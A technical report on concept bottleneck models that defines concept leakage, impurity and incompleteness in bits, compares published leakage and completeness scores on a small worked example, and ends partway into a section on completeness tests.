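# Telling apart concept leakage, concept impurity and concept incompleteness

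## Concept bottleneck models and three ways they fail

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first takes an input, such as a photograph, and predicts a list of concepts, which are properties that people have names for. It then uses only those concepts to predict the label, which is the answer somebody wants. Given a photograph of a bird, the model might output "red wings: yes; cone-shaped beak: yes; webbed feet: no" and predict "cardinal" from this list. The list is the bottleneck because all the information the second step gets about the photograph has to pass through it.

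*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their name and usual form. Its opening example is a radiologist who grades arthritis from knee x-rays with a model's help. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to grade, so the radiologist cannot find out whether it classified the joint space as too narrow, or what grade it would have predicted if it had not. A bottleneck model has an intermediate value for the joint space, which she can read and change.

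The scheme depends on the number representing only the joint space, which is often not the case. A concept's number can carry extra information about the label (leakage) or information about other concepts (impurity). The list of concepts can also lack something that the label depends on (incompleteness).

### The two parts and how to train them

The concept predictor maps the input to one output per concept, and the label predictor maps those outputs to a predicted label. Each training example needs the correct label and the correct value of every concept, called a concept label, which is usually 0 or 1. Training minimizes two losses. The concept loss measures how far the concept outputs are from the concept labels, and the label loss measures how far the predicted label is from the correct one.

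Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. In independent training the two parts learn separately, the label predictor from the true concept labels, and it meets predicted concepts only once the model is in use. In sequential training the concept predictor comes first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

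label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is a weight that the developer picks. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network that ignores the concepts; with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

An independently trained label predictor learns only from true concept values. A sequentially trained one can exploit any pattern in the concept outputs that correlates with the label, even if the pattern is unrelated to the concept. Joint training also encourages the concept predictor to produce such patterns, because the label loss updates it too.

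### Soft concepts, hard concepts and interventions

Most models pass the label predictor a graded number for each concept, called a soft concept. It may be a probability between 0 and 1, or the unbounded score behind that probability, called a logit. Some newer designs, such as concept embedding models, pass a whole vector per concept instead. A hard concept is a soft concept rounded to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Suppose the soft concept for "red wings" is 0.97 on one photograph and 0.71 on another. Rounding would make both 1, but without it the label predictor may learn that 0.71 is typical of one species and 0.97 of another.

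An intervention is a correction made by hand. For example, someone who sees that a bird's wings are black overwrites the output for "red wings" with 0, and the label predictor recomputes its answer. This is more awkward with logits because no particular logit means "true", so Koh and colleagues substituted the 95th or 5th percentile of the logit's values in training. They also trained a joint bird model that passed on probabilities instead of logits. Its error before any intervention was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version, but interventions on it worked better.

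Advocates of these models promise accuracy close to that of an ordinary network, explanations that a person can read, and predictions that a person can correct. Koh and colleagues had evidence on each point:

- On accuracy, their joint model for knee x-rays had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on a grade running from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On birds it was slightly worse, with 19.9% of species wrong against 17.5%.
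- The explanations take the form of what-ifs: change the joint-space concept, and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.
- As for correction, supplying the true values of just two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. (This was a simulation. The true values came from the dataset, and no radiologist sat at the machine.)

Explanation and correction both rely on each concept output matching the concept it is named after. A model can predict accurately without this match, so it can score well even when explanation and correction fail.

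### The bird dataset

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, the dataset most papers in this field use to test their models. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, annotated each picture, and different workers labelled similar bellies as red or reddish-brown.

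To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the pictures of crows had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every picture of a crow. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 binary concepts. Most later work uses this version.

Two features of CUB cause trouble later on. First, all photographs of a species share one set of concept labels, even when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these shared labels agree with the original annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Second, *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) showed that CUB's concept labels are highly correlated,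 so knowing one concept's true label reveals a good deal about others.

### Information, measured in bits

All three failures involve information that is missing or in the wrong place, and information theory provides a way to measure it in bits. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no answer settles the outcome. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

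Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. If a friend looks at a fair coin hidden under a cup and always reports the result correctly, the report carries one bit about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. A separate toss of another coin carries no information about the first.

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables when a third is already known. If two fair coins are tossed, the first coin alone provides zero bits of information about whether they match, but it provides one full bit to someone who already knows the second. So a variable can be uninformative by itself and still provide the missing information when combined with another.

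### The three failures

Leakage is information about the label that a concept output carries beyond the concept's own value. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an extreme case from handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They then removed every four and five from the data. Both concept labels were now 0 for every picture, so they had zero entropy and carried no information about the label, giving an expected accuracy of 50%. A label predictor using the soft concept outputs reached 69%. Training was sequential, so the concept predictor had never seen the odd-or-even labels. But its output for "is a four" still varied with the overall shape of the digit, closely enough to track the main axis along which the pictures differ, and that axis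 alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Impurity is information about other concepts in one concept's output, beyond what the true concepts already reveal about each other. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers. The concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. Because the numbers are independent, knowing one true concept doesn't help predict the others. Yet in a jointly trained model with all three concepts annotated, so none was missing, the output for the first number also helped predict whether the second was positive. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Impurity is harder to identify with birds, because an output for black wings that also helps predict a black tail may contain no more information about the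 tail than the true wing concept does.

Incompleteness means that the input contains information the label needs but none of the annotated concepts supplies. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Training the concept predictor better would not help, because even perfect predictions of the existing concepts would leave scales out. Incompleteness comes from the data and the choice of concepts, so it exists before anyone trains a model, whereas leakage and impurity belong to a particular trained model and may be much lower in another model trained on the same data.

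### Where the ideas came from

Models that predict through named properties existed before the term "concept bottleneck model". Koh and colleagues point to two systems from 2009, one for recognising faces and one for identifying animals, which networks trained end to end soon overtook in accuracy. Their 2020 paper revived the idea by showing that a modern network could include a bottleneck with little loss of accuracy. They also anticipated that concept sets might be incomplete. They suggested adding a side channel, a direct route from the input to the label, but warned that this would make the effect of interventions less clear, since the side channel might carry the same concept someone is trying to correct.

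The term "completeness" comes from work on a related problem, explaining existing networks. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures how much of a network's accuracy can be recovered from a set of concept scores. Its completeness score is 1 if the concepts recover all of the accuracy and 0 if they do no better than chance. In the paper's many-coin version of the matching puzzle above, leaving out a single concept lowers the score from 1 to 0, however many others remain.

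Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reported the first clear sign of extra information in bottleneck models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, where they trained knee x-ray models with one concept each. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while a label predictor given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models' concept outputs must therefore contain something besides the concept, because they predicted the label better than the concept's true value did. Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to training, especially joint training, and thought independent training might be the only safe kind.

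Mahinpei and colleagues studied this the same year and called it "information leakage". Their digit experiment showed that training the concept predictor without the task label is not enough to prevent leakage. They also used the terms "purity" and "impurities", but did not clearly distinguish these from leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero's group later defined a separate score for impurity.

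Researchers still use these terms loosely. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper counts impurity as one form of leakage and calls it "inter-concept leakage"; it calls the other form "task leakage". In this report, leakage always means extra information about the label. The problems are also causally linked. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) names an insufficient concept set as one of two reasons why models that learn from soft concepts predict labels better and respond worse to interventions.

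### Why the diagnosis matters

Mahinpei and colleagues also ran the three-number experiment without the third concept. The first two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label has to be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from these two concepts is 75%. A network given their true values scored exactly 75%. Jointly trained bottleneck models with the same two concepts scored above 90% when λ was small.

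The accuracy looks good only because leakage made up for an incomplete concept set. Each of the two outputs now predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The outputs were also impure, since each predicted the other's concept with an AUC of about 0.65. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between incompleteness, leakage and impurity, so it doesn't show what to repair.

Each failure needs a different repair. If a concept is missing, the remedy is to annotate it or to give the missing information a separate route. Forcing the existing outputs to be clean would only push this model back down to 75%. If the concept set is complete and the outputs still leak, new annotations would not help, and the remedy is to change the training or the form of the outputs, for instance by training the label predictor on true concept labels. The remedy for impurity is to reduce the dependence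 between outputs. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising the mutual information between them, but only where the concepts are independent. On CUB, where black wings and black tails occur together, this penalty would remove information that belongs in the outputs.

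## Definitions that keep the three failures apart

Each failure has its own measure, in bits, defined using four variables: the input X, the label Y, the true concept labels C, and the concept outputs Ĉ, which the model computes from X. Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, and Ĉᵢ is the model's output for it. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, and I(A; B | C) is their mutual information when C is already known. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known.

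All the definitions use the same small example. It has three independent fair bits, a, b and d, each of which could represent a feature that half of all photographs show. The label is their majority, so it is 1 if at least two of the bits are 1. The photograph shows all three bits, but the annotators recorded only a and b. This example reduces the three-number experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues to coin flips. All figures for the example and its variants are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a paper.

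### Incompleteness

Incompleteness is the label information that the input still offers to someone who knows every true concept label:

incompleteness = I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C).

In the example, a and b determine the label except when they disagree, which is half the time. In those cases the label equals d, a fair coin flip, so H(Y | C) is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bit. The photograph also shows d, so H(Y | X, C) is zero and incompleteness is 0.5 bit. The concept-only ceiling, the best possible accuracy from the true concept labels alone, is 75%, as in the original experiment.

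Researchers widely agree on this quantity but not on its name. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the assumption behind most bottleneck models as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, state the same assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the label.

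*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different condition, that incompleteness implies H(Y | C) > 0. This drops the second term of the formula. The omission makes no difference in the paper's setting, where the known and unknown concepts together determine the label, but it does with real data. Suppose annotators record all three bits, but a clerk flips one label in ten at random. H(Y | C) is now 0.469 bit, and no new concept could reduce it. I(Y; X | C) is zero, which correctly indicates that the concept set is complete.

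The second term also matters when the missing information is outside the input. If d were a bird's song, a photograph would not contain it. The ceiling would still be 75% and H(Y | C) would still be 0.5 bit, but incompleteness would be zero because no extra annotation of the photographs could help. Raising the ceiling would require audio recordings.

The older notion of completeness from Yeh and colleagues concerns an existing network's predictions, which may differ from the correct labels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a set of concepts as complete if their scores are a sufficient statistic for the network's output, meaning they retain everything relevant to it. It adds that replacing the network's output with the label makes completeness a property of the dataset. The dataset version is the one that corresponds to I(Y; X | C).

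### Impurity

Impurity involves two concepts, i and j, and ignores the label:

impurity of output i about concept j = I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The subtracted term measures how much the true value of concept i already reveals about concept j. So if a black-wings output carries no more information about the tail than the true wing label does, its impurity is correctly zero.

The comparison with the true labels comes from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who called a representation pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as the true labels would. They measured prediction by AUC, as a stand-in for mutual information. Espinosa Zarlenga later stated the condition in terms of mutual information itself, under the name inter-concept leakage, which occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for i ≠ j. If i and j were the same, the inequality could never hold, because I(Cᵢ; Cᵢ) is the concept's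 entire entropy, which is the most information any output can carry about it.

A single soft output can encode a second concept as well as its own. Suppose the output for a is 0.9 when both a and b are 1, 0.7 when only a is, 0.3 when only b is, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding this number always gives the correct value of a, so the output has perfect concept accuracy. But anyone who reads the unrounded number also learns b. I(Ĉₐ; b) is 1 bit while I(a; b) is zero, so the impurity is 1 bit. We call this the (a, b) output because it encodes both bits.

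### Leakage in one output

There are two reasonable ways to measure leakage. One examines each output separately and compares it with its own concept:

per-concept leakage = I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y).

The true value of a matches the majority label unless b and d both differ from it. This happens one time in four, so knowing a removes 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bit of the label's one bit of uncertainty. The (a, b) output removes 0.5 bit, because a and b determine the label half the time. The output's per-concept leakage is therefore 0.5 − 0.189 = 0.311 bit.

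If the same four numbers encode a and d instead of a and b, the (a, d) output also has perfect concept accuracy. It has no impurity with respect to b, because neither a nor d carries any information about b. Its per-concept leakage is again 0.311 bit, because b and d count equally in a majority vote.

The two outputs have the same score but affect the label predictor differently. The (a, b) output repeats a bit that the output for b already supplies, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%. The (a, d) output adds the bit that nobody annotated, so accuracy can reach 100%.

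Dividing per-concept leakage by the entropy of the label, and replacing negative results with zero, gives the most common published score. It is the concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2025:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

In the example, H(Y) is 1 bit, so dividing by it changes nothing and CTL is 0.311 for both outputs. The division has a large effect when there are many classes. If 200 bird species were equally common, H(Y) would be 7.64 bits, and an output that leaked one full bit would have a CTL of 0.13. Papers usually report the average over concepts, which lowers the number further. If one of a model's 112 outputs leaked this much and the rest were clean, the average would be about 0.001.

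### Leakage across the whole set

The alternative is to pool the outputs and ask what they add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

set-level leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Makonnen and colleagues propose this measure, which distinguishes the two outputs. Someone who knows a and b learns nothing from the (a, b) output, so its set-level leakage is zero. Learning d from the (a, d) output removes the remaining 0.5 bit of uncertainty, so its set-level leakage is 0.5 bit.

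In the second case set-level leakage equals incompleteness, and it could not have been larger. The proof expands one quantity in two ways:

The model computes Ĉ from X, so Ĉ adds no information about Y once X is known. Therefore, I(Y; X, Ĉ | C) = I(Y; X | C) + I(Y; Ĉ | X, C) = I(Y; X | C).

I(Y; X, Ĉ | C) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) + I(Y; X | Ĉ, C) ≥ I(Y; Ĉ | C), because conditional mutual information is never negative.

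So I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; X | C). Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same inequality for the part of a concept representation that an intervention does not change. The term dropped in the second line, I(Y; X | Ĉ, C), is the label information that neither the concepts nor the outputs supply. It is 0.5 bit with the (a, b) output and zero with the (a, d) output.

The bound is useful for diagnosing a model. If set-level leakage is genuinely above zero, the concept set must be incomplete, because with a complete set this leakage is zero for every model, even a very badly behaved one.

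### Where each leakage measure fails

To see how bad such a model can be, suppose the annotators also record d, which makes the concept set complete, and the output for a encodes both a and the label. Rounding the output still gives the right value of a. But the label predictor can use this output alone, in which case correcting b or d by hand would not change the prediction. The output carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, while a alone carries 0.189 bit, so per-concept leakage is 0.811 bit. Set-level leakage is zero because a, b and d together already determine the label, which is their majority.

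Here is the example with five different outputs for a. The other outputs are exact copies of their concepts. Impurity is how much a's output reveals about b, and all quantities except accuracy are in bits.

| Annotated | a's output encodes | Incompleteness | Impurity | Per-concept leakage | Set-level leakage | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| a, b | a and b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 75% |
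| a, b | a and d | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 100% |
| a, b | d only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| a, b, d | a and the label | 0 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 | 100% |

The row with "d only" exposes a weakness in the per-concept measure. This output has lost a altogether and carries d instead, which is pure leakage, yet its score is zero. The reason is that the per-concept measure is a net figure:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) = I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ) − I(Cᵢ; Y | Ĉᵢ).

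The first term on the right is the label information that the output carries beyond its concept, and the second is the label information in the concept that the output loses. Here both are 0.311 bit, so they cancel. When an output determines its concept exactly, as in the other four rows, the second term is zero and cannot offset the first.

A milder mixture is harder to notice than an output that gets its own concept right only half the time. Suppose the output is a hard concept, either 0 or 1, that copies a on 90% of photographs and d on the other 10%, with some irrelevant detail of the picture determining which. Its concept accuracy is 95% and its per-concept leakage is still exactly zero, but set-level leakage is small and nonzero, at 0.026 bit, even though the concept is hard.

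The per-concept measure also misses information that is useful only in combination. This happens when the label is parity instead of majority, so that Y is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1, and again only a and b are annotated. Neither a nor the (a, d) output reveals anything about parity on its own, so per-concept leakage is zero. But the (a, d) output and b together determine the label. Set-level leakage is 1 bit, and accuracy can rise from 50% to 100%.

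Neither measure is enough on its own. The per-concept measure gives the same score to an output that repeats an annotated concept as to one that supplies a missing concept, and it can be zero when information leaks. Set-level leakage avoids both problems, but if the concept set is complete, it is zero even for an output that contains the answer outright.

Impurity can miss per-concept leakage because, as defined above, it takes the other concepts one at a time. It does not miss it in this last output. The label is a function of a, b and d, so any label information beyond a must be information about b and d taken together, and the table shows 0.311 bit of impurity about b, with the same amount about d. But with a parity label, an output that encodes a and the label reveals whether b and d match, and nothing about either of them alone. Its impurity and set-level leakage are both zero, and only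 per-concept leakage, at 1 bit, detects the problem.

Any claim that a model leaks or that its outputs are impure is also relative to a particular set of annotated concepts. If someone annotates d without changing the model that produces the (a, d) output, incompleteness falls from 0.5 bit to zero, and set-level leakage has to fall with it. The output now has 1 bit of impurity about d, which was not counted before because d was not on the list of concepts. Per-concept leakage stays at 0.311 bit.

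### What other papers mean by leakage

The literature uses "leakage" for all of these quantities and a few more. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it most broadly, covering both impurity ("inter-concept leakage") and per-concept leakage ("task leakage"). Verghese and colleagues likewise define leakage as extra information about other concepts or about the task. The two parts have separate formulas, but they overlap. By these formulas, the (a, b) output has 0.311 bit of task leakage, although the annotated concepts together already supply everything it contains about the label.

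"Task leakage" has two meanings. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define it as I(Y; X | C) > 0, which is incompleteness. On that definition the first row of the table has task leakage, even though every output there is a perfect copy of its concept. The definition therefore treats a property of the data as a fault of the model. Incompleteness is an upper bound on leakage at set level, but a model with an incomplete concept set need not leak at all. Barbiero and colleagues use "concept leakage" for information about other concepts and argue that it is always undesirable, whereas well-controlled task leakage can be useful.

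**Per-concept scores.** CTL gives the (a, b) and (a, d) outputs equal scores, so it does not separate leakage from impurity. This matters because some papers define leakage for the whole set of concepts but measure it one concept at a time. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, defines leakage as predictive information in the bottleneck beyond the concepts it should represent. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly defines it as information about the target that the concept labels do not contain. The (a, b) output does not leak under either definition, but *CBM-Bench* measures leakage by average CTL, which would give that model a score of 0.156.

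The companion to CTL is the interconcept leakage score, ICL. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it in this form, with a slightly different normalisation from the original:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)] / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ))).

ICL resembles impurity, but it compares two outputs, whereas impurity compares an output with a true concept. This matters when a concept is missing. Suppose the output for a encodes a and d, and the output for b encodes b and d. Neither output contains information about the other's concept, so there is no impurity. But both encode d, so I(Ĉₐ; Ĉ_b) is 1 bit and ICL is 0.5. ICL therefore counts both impurity and leakage shared by several outputs, without distinguishing them. This case is realistic, since each output in the two-concept version of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment helped predict the missing third concept.

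**Set-level information.** Makonnen and colleagues' measure separates leakage from impurity and is never larger than incompleteness. They attribute leakage to incomplete concept sets, where the input and the label remain dependent given the concepts. This follows from the bound above for their measure, but it is false for per-concept leakage, since the last row of the table has a complete concept set and the highest score.

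*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) sets a stricter standard by requiring each representation Zⱼ to contain its own concept and nothing else from the input, written as I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0. Meeting this condition rules out both impurity and leakage, but almost any fault can make an output fail it. I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) is 1 bit for the (a, b) output, for the (a, d) output, and for an output that encodes a along with some background texture unrelated to the label or any concept. It also counts ordinary mistakes. A deterministic 0-or-1 output that is wrong about a on one photograph in twenty, equally often in each direction, scores 0.286 bit because its errors depend on the picture.

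Irrelevant information of this kind does appear in trained models. In one experiment by Almudévar and colleagues, the label was the shape of a computer-drawn object, which was unrelated to the object's orientation. The representations of a standard concept bottleneck model removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the true concepts revealed. With a model trained with a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), this fell to zero. Almudévar and colleagues call this information task-unrelated leakage. By the definitions used here, it is none of the three failures, because it concerns neither the label nor another annotated concept.

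In their experiments, Almudévar and colleagues measured a narrower quantity, I(Nⱼ; Z | C), where Nⱼ is a known property of the input that they left out of the concept set. This quantity is more useful for diagnosis because it shows which property has leaked, and it lets them report label-relevant and label-irrelevant properties separately. However, it requires annotations for the omitted property.

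*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) departs furthest from the usage here. It describes leakage as "spurious or task-irrelevant information" in the concept outputs and measures it with the impurity scores of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. A low score is not direct evidence about extra label information. The (a, d) output has no impurity, yet it leaks as much as any output in the example can.

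"Purity" does not have a stable meaning either. For each true concept, *CBM-Bench* finds the two outputs that agree with it best and takes the gap between their agreement scores, so a pure model is one in which a single output clearly matches each concept. This measure does not correct for correlations between the true concepts. If nearly every bird with black wings also has a black tail, perfect outputs for the two concepts will both agree well with either one. The gap will be small, and the model will appear impure because the two traits occur together.

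**Surplus accuracy.** Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid bits and define leakage by how far a model beats the concept-only ceiling:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

The (a, d) output allows a surplus of 25 percentage points, while the (a, b) output allows none. Any genuine surplus proves set-level leakage, because if the outputs added nothing to the true concepts, no label predictor could use them to exceed the ceiling. Leakage can also occur without a surplus. The "d only" output leaks 0.5 bit, but its accuracy only matches the ceiling because losing a lowers accuracy by as much as d raises it.

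A leak can also change the model's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose that, among photographs with identical concept labels, a hidden feature makes the probability of disease either 60% or 90%, equally often. The best guess is "disease" in both cases, and it is right 75% of the time whether or not the model uses the feature. An output that encodes the feature leaks 0.091 bit, but Λ stays at zero. A doctor who reads the predicted probability would see 60% or 90% instead of 75%.

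All these definitions assume that the label predictor receives only the concept outputs. Suppose instead that the outputs for a and b are exact copies, and a side channel passes d straight to the label predictor. Accuracy is then 100%. Impurity and both kinds of leakage are zero if Ĉ contains only the named outputs, but set-level leakage is 0.5 bit if Ĉ includes the side channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt side channels because, they argue, a model with one can legitimately exceed the ceiling. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the side channel as a representation that all the concepts share, and so counts what it carries as leakage. This report defines leakage as information in a concept output, so what the side channel carries needs to be counted separately.

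Leaving out that entry can make a model look cleaner than it is. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average CTL and ICL for four designs, each trained once. A standard concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052, a concept embedding model had 0.098, and a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a distribution, had 0.108. An energy-based model, which scores how well inputs, concepts and labels fit together, had a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of zero. Its low scores do not reflect cleaner concepts in any useful sense, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so label information never had to pass through them.

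## Testing whether the concept set is complete

The test for incompleteness comes first because it needs only inputs, labels and true concept labels, so anyone who has these can run it before building a concept bottleneck model. The test also gives an upper limit to compare that model's accuracy with.

PartImageNet, a set of photographs annotated with object parts, shows how misleading accuracy can be without the ceiling. In *CBM-Bench*, soft models reached 71–75% on it, close to the 77% of an ordinary network, and their concept accuracy was 98–99%. But PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and the ceiling, measured by a predictor given the true concept labels, was only about 12%. Hard models scored 9–10%. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from something in their outputs other than the values of the 40 concepts.

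### Finding the ceiling

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train several label predictors on the true concept labels, from a linear one, such as logistic regression, to flexible ones, such as boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
2. Take the best test accuracy as the concept-only ceiling. (With a small test set, it is safer to choose the winner on separate validation data, since the best of several test scores is partly luck.)
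3. Train an unrestricted model, meaning an ordinary network that can use everything in the input, and compare its accuracy with the ceiling.

In the majority-of-three example, where annotators recorded a and b but not d, the first two steps give 75% accuracy and the third gives 100%. The 25-point difference is the accuracy lost by leaving d out of the concept set.

The comparison can miss an incomplete concept set when the annotators knew something that the photograph doesn't show. Suppose they could see b by handling the bird, but the photograph shows only a and d. The concept labels and the photograph each allow 75% accuracy, so there is no gap, even though the photograph contains d, which the concept set lacks. A third model that receives both the input and the true concept labels would reach 100%, showing that the concept set is incomplete. This third model is worth training whenever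 the concept labels come from anything other than the input.

Accuracy also misses information that changes a model's confidence but not its answer. Log loss reflects this information because it is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The log loss of the concept-only model estimates H(Y | C), and that of the combined model estimates H(Y | X, C), so the difference between them estimates incompleteness in bits. In the example, the difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bit. An imperfect model's expected log loss is higher than the true entropy, so both estimates tend to be too high, and their difference can be too high or too low.

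### A completeness score based on information

Havasi and colleagues turn the same quantities into a score between 0 and 1:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; X, C).

The numerator is the label information in the true concepts, and the denominator is the label information in the concepts and the input together. They differ by I(Y; X | C), which is the incompleteness. The score is therefore 1 exactly when the incompleteness is zero, and 0 when the concepts alone contain no information about the label.

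To estimate it, Havasi and colleagues train a model whose side channel passes a set of unnamed binary values, Z, to the label predictor. A second, small network then learns to guess Z from the true concept labels alone. This gives two versions of the label prediction, one with Z from the input and one with Z guessed from the concepts:

completeness ≈ [H(Y) − log loss with Z guessed from C] / [H(Y) − log loss with Z from X].

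If the guess works as well as the original, the side channel adds nothing to the concepts and the score is 1. In the majority example, a well-trained side channel would learn d. With d read from the photograph, the log loss is zero, so the denominator is 1 bit. Since a and b carry no information about d, the guess is no better than chance. The log loss then rises to 0.5 bit and the score is 0.5.

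Havasi and colleagues treat the full concept sets of both their datasets as complete, with a completeness score of 1. MIMIC-III consists of hospital records. Its label is an early-warning score from 0 to 15 that summarises a patient's vital signs, and its 22 concepts are conditions such as "severe fever". A completeness score of 1 is expected there because Havasi and colleagues defined the concepts from the same vital signs used to calculate the label. In CUB, all images of a species have the same concept labels, so these labels identify the species unless two species have identical lists.

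When they trained on only some groups of concepts, the score dropped below 1. On CUB, it returned to 1 before accuracy from the true concept labels peaked. They attribute this to concepts that describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Like the bird's song in the earlier example, such a concept affects the ceiling but not completeness.

The estimate depends on the side channel finding whatever the concepts lack. If it never learns to recognise d, both versions of the prediction are equally poor, so an incomplete set scores 1. Havasi and colleagues used 20 unnamed values for the hospital data and 100 for CUB, after finding that more did not noticeably improve predictions. This rules out a side channel that is too narrow, but the image network may still be too weak to find what the concepts lack.

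### A completeness score based on accuracy

The older score, from Yeh and colleagues, starts from a network that somebody has already trained:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (the network's accuracy − chance).

Their concepts are directions in one of the network's hidden layers, and a concept score measures how strongly a part of the image activates that direction. To find the best accuracy, they train a small network with 500 hidden units to rebuild the hidden layer from the concept scores, then run the rest of the original network unchanged. This takes less computation than training a new classifier, and it makes the result depend on the network they want to explain.

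A high score does not show that the concepts hold all the label information in the input, as Havasi and colleagues point out. The main reason is that the score's denominator reflects only what the network learned. Suppose a network cannot detect d in the photographs and so reaches only 75% accuracy. The concepts a and b also allow 75%, so they get a perfect score even though they miss half a bit of label information. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's completeness error as the smallest error with which any function of the concept representations can reproduce the model's outputs. This makes the dependence on the network explicit, since the definition doesn't include the correct label.

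Another reason is that accuracy changes only when the best guess changes. The majority label matches a 75% of the time, so 75% is the best accuracy with a alone. Adding b leaves the best accuracy at 75%, but the guess is now certain to be right half the time and has a 50% chance otherwise. The information-based score therefore rises from 0.19 to 0.5, while the accuracy-based score stays at 0.5.

The table shows both scores for the example, calculated with true concept labels instead of Yeh and colleagues' concept scores. In the last row, a clerk has flipped one label in ten at random.

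| Annotated | Network | Concept-only ceiling | Network's accuracy | Accuracy-based score | Information-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | sees a, b and d | 75% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| a, b | sees a, b and d | 75% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b | cannot see d | 75% | 75% | 1 | 0.5 |
| a, b, d | sees a, b and d; noisy labels | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The version of this score that describes a dataset instead of a network divides by 100% minus chance. The score then no longer depends on a weak network, but this introduces a different error. In the last row, the score falls to (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8, although no concept is missing.

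In real networks, Yeh and colleagues' concept scores are graded numbers, with a separate score for each part of the image. Like soft concepts, these scores can carry more information than whether the concept is present, so true 0-or-1 labels are the better input for diagnosing a bottleneck model.

### How the test can mislead

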